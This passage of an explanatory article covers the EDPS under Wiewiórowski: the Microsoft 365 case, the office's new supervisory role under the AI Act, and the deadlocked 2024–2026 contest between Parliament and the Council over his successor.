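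Critics concentrated on US access to data. Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath on 10 June 2025, seven weeks before the announcement. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can’t protect European data*, he could not guarantee that data on French citizens would never reach US authorities without French approval. The article called the closure a "regulatory victory" for Microsoft, which is unfair because the case forced changes to the contract. But the testimony points to a problem that no contract can fix, because a US company has to answer to US law as well as to its customer.

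The outcome only partly met the goals of the 2020 strategy. Wiewiórowski had wanted the institutions to review their software contracts, and the Commission, the largest of them, did so under his order. He had also wanted them to depend less on dominant suppliers, but the Commission was still using Microsoft 365 when the case closed. The closure also didn't settle whether the original decision had been right, which was the issue in the two lawsuits.

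### Artificial intelligence and the growing workload

Wiewiórowski soon asked for more than the moratorium on biometric recognition. In June 2021 the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board issued a joint opinion on the Commission's draft AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Board, which replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018, brings together the national authorities and the EDPS. The two bodies called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, regardless of who used it or why.

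Lawmakers adopted a much narrower ban in 2024. It applies to police use of live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack. Police can still run recognition software on recorded footage, subject to conditions. The best argument against a total ban is that it would stop police from scanning a station for a kidnapped child, which few people would want. The EDPS was concerned about everyone else in the station, whose faces the system would also have to scan.

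Wiewiórowski had more success with another of the strategy's requests, that EU institutions follow the same AI rules as the member states. The AI Act covers the institutions and makes the EDPS their market surveillance authority, which checks whether the AI systems they use meet the law's requirements. The EDPS is also to be a notified body, which assesses certain high-risk systems before they enter service. The two roles could conflict, because the office may have to investigate a system it approved.

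The EDPS (2026) still described both roles as "upcoming" when it presented its 2025 annual report in May 2026. It had set up an AI Unit, surveyed the AI systems in use across the institutions and started a pilot sandbox, in which institutions can test a system under the regulator's guidance. It was also preparing to supervise AI in policing and migration, where the institutions hold some of their most sensitive files. According to the EDPS, a network of AI Act contact people from the institutions had met for the third time by early 2026. These preparations do not yet show how Wiewiórowski would act against an institution whose AI system broke the rules.

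The EDPS answered 145 legislative consultations in 2025, its highest number in a single year, and continued to audit large IT systems at Europol, the border agency Frontex and the judicial cooperation agency Eurojust. It also took a permanent seat on a new board for the institutions' cybersecurity. In February 2026 it issued a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Board on the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package for simplifying EU digital law, which includes the proposal for a narrower definition of personal data. The two bodies supported simplification in general but raised what they called key concerns. In another opinion from the same period, the EDPS warned lawmakers against indiscriminately scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material.

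Wiewiórowski had clashed with the Commission over that subject before. According to heise online's *Too critical?*, he rebuked it in December 2024 for using particularly sensitive personal data to target advertisements promoting its plan for such scanning. However, the article also reported that some of his staff felt held back, and that liberal and left-wing members of Parliament thought he had become too lenient on certain kinds of surveillance, citing his supportive opinion on a new agreement to share air passengers' data with Canada.

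## The contested selection for the next mandate, 2024–2026

Those doubts mattered because Wiewiórowski was asking Parliament for a second term. He needed both Parliament and the Council to agree, but they wanted different candidates.

### The appointment rules

Under Article 53 of Regulation 2018/1725, the Commission first issues a public call for candidates, open to anyone interested across the Union. It then publishes a list of at least three candidates, who must have expert knowledge of data protection and independence "beyond doubt". LIBE may hold a hearing and express a preference. Parliament and the Council then appoint one person from the list "by common accord" for a five-year term, renewable once.

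The requirement of common accord gives each institution a veto. Article 53 sets no deadline for agreement and has no tie-break, such as a casting vote or a default winner. This caused no problem in 2019 because both institutions preferred Wiewiórowski.

Under the article, a Supervisor due for normal replacement "shall nevertheless remain in office until he or she has been replaced". The duties end with replacement, resignation, dismissal or compulsory retirement, not with the expiry of the five-year term. This rule spares the EU the kind of gap Poland had after Wiewiórowski left for Brussels. It also allows Parliament and the Council to disagree for years without having to justify a vacancy.

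### A late shortlist

The Commission consulted Parliament and the Council about the vacancy in good time, in April 2024, according to the file list in Fanta's *EDPS appointment procedure* (2025), a request for documents by a journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money. The process then fell behind schedule. Officials extended the application deadline, and both the rapporteur assigned to the procedure and a member of the panel that screened the candidates withdrew. The first interviews took place in October, and the candidates went to an assessment centre later that month, as Euronews (2024) reported.

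The Commission had a final shortlist by 18 November, but Wiewiórowski's term ended on 5 December. Kroet (2024), a Euronews reporter, wrote that members of Parliament feared they had no time left to question the candidates that year. LIBE had planned its hearings for the second half of November but moved them to January.

The IAPP attributed the postponement to candidates and member states needing more time to prepare. Linkomies, in *Appointment of the next EDPS is delayed*, blamed the Commission for producing the shortlist late, and the dates support that view. In 2019 the institutions took 36 days to get from the shortlist to a signed appointment, with no disagreement to resolve. At the same pace, a shortlist finished on 18 November would have led to an appointment on 24 December.

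### Four candidates

Three people challenged Wiewiórowski. Bruno Gencarelli, an Italian, had spent twelve years in managerial data protection posts at the Commission. François Pellegrini, a computer science professor in Bordeaux, had sat on the board of CNIL, the French data protection authority, from 2014 to 2024. Anna Pouliou, a lawyer, chaired the data protection commission at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and would have been the first woman to become Supervisor.

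All four candidates submitted written answers to LIBE. According to Kroet's *Who are the four contenders to be the next EU privacy chief?* (2025), Wiewiórowski promised to prioritise artificial intelligence and wrote that the EU institutions would soon need guidelines on deploying it safely. Gencarelli's top priority was to prepare the office for its new responsibilities as AI made the regulatory system more complicated. Pellegrini wanted a proactive regulator with technical as well as legal expertise, which he could credibly offer as a computer scientist.

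Pouliou hoped to make the office a leader in "innovation-friendly digital ethics". She also wanted regular talks with the institutions to deal with problems before mistakes happened and to safeguard the Union's reputation. Safeguarding the Union's reputation is an odd aim for a regulator, who will sometimes have to publish findings that damage it.

The Council heard the candidates in private, and LIBE questioned them in public on 16 January 2025. Members asked how they would balance security against fundamental rights and handle AI, and what they thought of pressure from large technology companies and a possible tariff war with the United States. They also asked each candidate for guarantees of independence, according to IAPP. Gencarelli argued for more resources, compliance tools such as certification, and closer work with national authorities, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *LIBE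 Committee recommends Bruno Gencarelli to be the new EDPS*.

One of the security topics was data retention, the rules that require companies to keep customers' communications records so that police can consult them later. In his written answers, Gencarelli offered to help find solutions for police access and retention that complied with data protection law. heise online fairly called his position unclear, since both supporters and opponents of retention could accept that statement. Wiewiórowski's record was mixed, because he had sued over Europol's data but supported the air passenger agreement with Canada.

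### Two votes, two winners

LIBE voted by secret ballot after the hearing. Gencarelli received 32 votes, Pellegrini 30, Wiewiórowski 26 and Pouliou 11, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog*.

Those totals add up to 99, but LIBE has 75 seats, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament confirms the list and size of its committees and delegations*. At least 24 votes must have come from members who had already voted for someone else. Parliament's announcement of the result does not specify how many votes each member had. The same committee cast 64 votes in 2019. The European Parliament's *MEPs want Andrés Ritter as the next EU Chief Prosecutor* reports that members cast 68 when they later ranked candidates for that post. Both figures are consistent with one vote per member.

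The margins are therefore hard to interpret. Gencarelli's two-vote lead could have come entirely from members who also voted for Pellegrini, and it is weak evidence that more members wanted Gencarelli in the job. Wiewiórowski's 26 votes are not comparable with the 36 he won in 2019. It is safe to conclude that fewer members were willing to support Wiewiórowski than to support either of the two men ahead of him, and that nobody had the support of half the committee's 75 seats.

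On 17 January Coreper ranked Wiewiórowski first and Gencarelli second. Poland held the Council's rotating presidency and would normally have led the talks with Parliament. Because the Council's favourite was Polish, that task went to the next three countries in line, Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland (Bonini, 2025, *EU Council chooses Wiewiórowski over Gencarelli for European privacy guarantor role*). An EU diplomat confirmed the ranking to Table.Media (*EDPS*, 2025).

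### A Commission official supervising the Commission

In late January a think tank, the Centre for AI & Digital Humanism, opposed Gencarelli in a letter to the presidents of Parliament and the Commission, which a group of privacy professors signed. According to Kroet, in *EU official should not get top privacy job, says think tank*, the signatories argued that the Supervisor should not come from the Commission's ranks, and that appointing Gencarelli would create a risk of conflict and put the office's legitimacy at stake. They wanted a candidate whose independence was "beyond doubt", the test in Article 53.

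No Commission official had held the post before. Hustinx, Buttarelli and Wiewiórowski all came from national data protection authorities, as Kroet noted in *Selection process for EU privacy chief triggers complaints to ombudsman*. The Commission is the largest institution the EDPS supervises, and in January 2025 it was still in dispute with the office over Microsoft 365.

Gencarelli replied in his written answers that the Supervisor has a duty to decide independently and that he could do so while working with EU authorities and outside groups. He presented his years of negotiating data protection laws and international agreements as preparation for the job. The law also gives his argument some support. The Supervisor may not take instructions from anyone, earns the same as a judge of the Court of Justice and has sole authority over the office's staff. Only the Court can dismiss a Supervisor,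 so the Commission could not punish a former colleague for an unwelcome decision.

Wiewiórowski himself had moved straight from a ministry to the Polish regulator in 2010, so a rule disqualifying candidates with a career in the administration would also have prevented Poland from appointing him.

A narrower objection to Gencarelli, and one that is harder to answer, is that as Supervisor he would have had to judge data transfers made under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework after leading the Commission's negotiations on it. The framework replaced the arrangement at issue in Schrems II and was already under legal challenge. He could have recused himself from those cases, but the office has had no Assistant Supervisor since 2019, and it isn't clear who would have decided them instead.

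Gencarelli went on leave from the EU civil service while the selection continued. A Supervisor who could return to a Commission job afterwards would have a reason to stay on good terms with the Commission. Resigning from the civil service would remove much of that incentive.

Some critics also questioned the shortlist. An opinion article in Computer Weekly cited an open letter from academics arguing that the Commission may have steered the pre-selection towards a candidate whose career matches Gencarelli's. The files that Fanta obtained give that claim little support. The Commission had asked an outsider, the registrar of the Court of Justice, to chair the screening panel, whose members filled in conflict-of-interest forms. But the Commission blacked out parts of the panel's report and of its own appointments committee's opinion, so the files can't rule out favouritism.

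### Too critical, or too lenient?

The case for keeping Wiewiórowski rested on his experience and his distance from the Commission. He had run the office for five years, had challenged both the Commission and Europol, and was already preparing for the AI Act. A newcomer would have needed months to learn the job just as the office's new duties under the Act began.

There were reasonable arguments for choosing someone else. Some of his staff were reportedly unhappy, and he had been at the EDPS since 2014. A second term would presumably run for five years from appointment, so one starting in 2027 would keep him there until 2032. He also had a conflict of interest, because the EDPS supervises Parliament and the Council, and a Supervisor who wants a second term needs the votes of both. Every incumbent who seeks renewal has this conflict, but his has now lasted two years longer than legislators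 presumably intended.

heise online asked in its headline whether he had been "too critical" and reported that MEPs had voted him out. LIBE had no power to do that, as it could only express a preference. The question about motive is more interesting. The ballot was secret and members did not have to give reasons, so the best evidence is what journalists learned about the political groups.

According to heise, the centre-right European People's Party favoured Gencarelli, and members further to the right apparently followed. Some of them may well have wanted a Supervisor who would cause the Commission and the police less trouble than Wiewiórowski had. The liberal Renew group, the Greens and the Left supported Pellegrini, who had a reputation at CNIL as an assertive defender of fundamental rights. Members from that side of Parliament had complained that Wiewiórowski was too lenient on surveillance,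 so if the report is right, he lost support on both sides.

Revenge may explain some of the votes in LIBE, but it doesn't explain the whole result. The Council's choice is further evidence of this, because the member states' ambassadors ranked Wiewiórowski first even though he had fought their governments over Europol's data.

### The deadlock

Parliament and the Council began by working out how to negotiate. The title of a Council document of 23 January 2025, which the Austrian Parliament lists as *Letter to the European Parliament on the procedure for the appointment* (2025), shows that the procedure was still under discussion. According to Kroet's *Decision on next EU privacy chief postponed to March*, Parliament's group leaders endorsed LIBE's choice soon afterwards, but the format of the joint committee was still undecided.

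Two rounds of talks failed. Parliament voted again on 7 April and the Council on 8 April, with the same results as in January, as Stieffatre reported in *European Parliament and EU Council unable to agree on appointment*. The negotiators had planned a third round for 10 April, but the Danish side had not confirmed it.

The Computer Weekly article objected that LIBE had restricted its second vote to two candidates. If this was the April vote, the two were presumably Gencarelli and Wiewiórowski, each the favourite of one institution. The restriction was a sensible way to test whether either side would give in, but it excluded Pellegrini, who had finished two votes behind Gencarelli in January and had never worked for the Commission. He was an obvious compromise candidate, although there is no public sign that the Council would have accepted him.

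Representatives met again in early summer but had held no further meetings by 19 November 2025. Denmark, which then held the Council presidency, hoped to finish by the end of the year, according to Euronews' *Denmark aims to break EU privacy chief deadlock before year's end* (2025). The office of Javier Zarzalejos, the LIBE chair responsible for arranging the meetings on Parliament's side, did not answer Euronews' questions. Euronews recalled a delay in 2014, when the selection panel decided that none of the candidates was good enough. Finding better candidates could solve that problem, but in 2025 each institution already had a qualified candidate it liked.

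The rule that keeps the incumbent in office gives the Council less reason to compromise than Parliament has. The Council wanted Wiewiórowski, and he stays in office until the two sides agree, while Parliament gets its candidate only if the Council changes its mind. This doesn't prove that the Council's ambassadors have stalled on purpose.

### Letters without answers

The dispute over Gencarelli also reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU institutions. By the summer of 2025, the office had received two complaints about the selection. It opened an inquiry into one, about a June letter warning Commission President Ursula von der Leyen that a candidate might have a conflict of interest. Von der Leyen had neither answered nor acknowledged the letter. Kroet reported in *Ombudsman opens inquiry into Commission's silence on EU privacy chief* that the Ombudsman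 gave the Commission until 12 September to reply, or at least to confirm receipt and say when it would reply.

The Ombudsman's inquiry covered only the missing reply, not whether Gencarelli had a conflict of interest or whether the Commission had steered the shortlist. Calling it an investigation of the selection overstates the official backing for the critics' case.

The European Ombudsman opened a second inquiry on 19 December 2025 into Parliament's failure to answer a letter about the selection. The Ombudsman closed it on 17 February 2026 as settled by the institution (European Ombudsman, *The European Parliament's failure to reply to a letter*, 2025), presumably because Parliament had replied. The institutions could have avoided both cases by replying, and their silence made a contested procedure look worse.

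### In office without a term

Wiewiórowski is still the lawful Supervisor under Article 53 of Regulation 2018/1725, so the post is not vacant, and the EDPS website still listed him as Supervisor on 3 December 2026. "Caretaker" is a more accurate description, though the Regulation does not reduce his powers. He can still investigate, issue orders and impose fines. In 2025, for example, he found that the Committee of the Regions and the European Defence Agency had dismissed their data protection officers early without the EDPS's prior consent, which the law requires.

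On 7 May 2026 he reported those cases to LIBE, the committee that had ranked him third sixteen months earlier. The written text of his speech, published as *Annual Report 2025*, describes 2025 as "yet another year of this prolonged term" (Wiewiórowski, 2026). On the same day the EDPS (2026) stated that the selection was still going on.

Wiewiórowski no longer has secure tenure. During his five-year term, only the Court of Justice could remove him, and only if he no longer met the conditions for the job or had committed serious misconduct. Since December 2024, Parliament and the Council, both of which he supervises, have been able to end his time in office at any time by agreeing on a successor, without giving a reason. There is no evidence that either has used this power to influence his decisions, but legal protection from removal is meant to make it unnecessary to look for such evidence.

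People close to the office have said that the delay is harmful. In January 2026 a senior EDPS official said that the choice of Supervisor mattered for the authority's "stability and authority" (Newman, 2026, *Decision on next EU data privacy watchdog head needed*). In October Kelber, the former German commissioner, wrote that such delays damage supervisory authorities that are supposed to be independent. He had been a caretaker himself and was glad that German law had limited his caretaker term to six months.

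A similar limit in Brussels would have expired in June 2025. It would have given Parliament and the Council a reason to agree and removed the Council's advantage from waiting. If they had still failed to agree, the EU would have had no Supervisor in the month before the office closed the Microsoft 365 case. A limit would work better with a tie-break, such as a final vote between the two institutions' favourites under rules agreed in advance. The Commission has treated the lack of a deadline as a sufficient answer, telling Euronews that the current Supervisor "stays in place until the new one is appointed".
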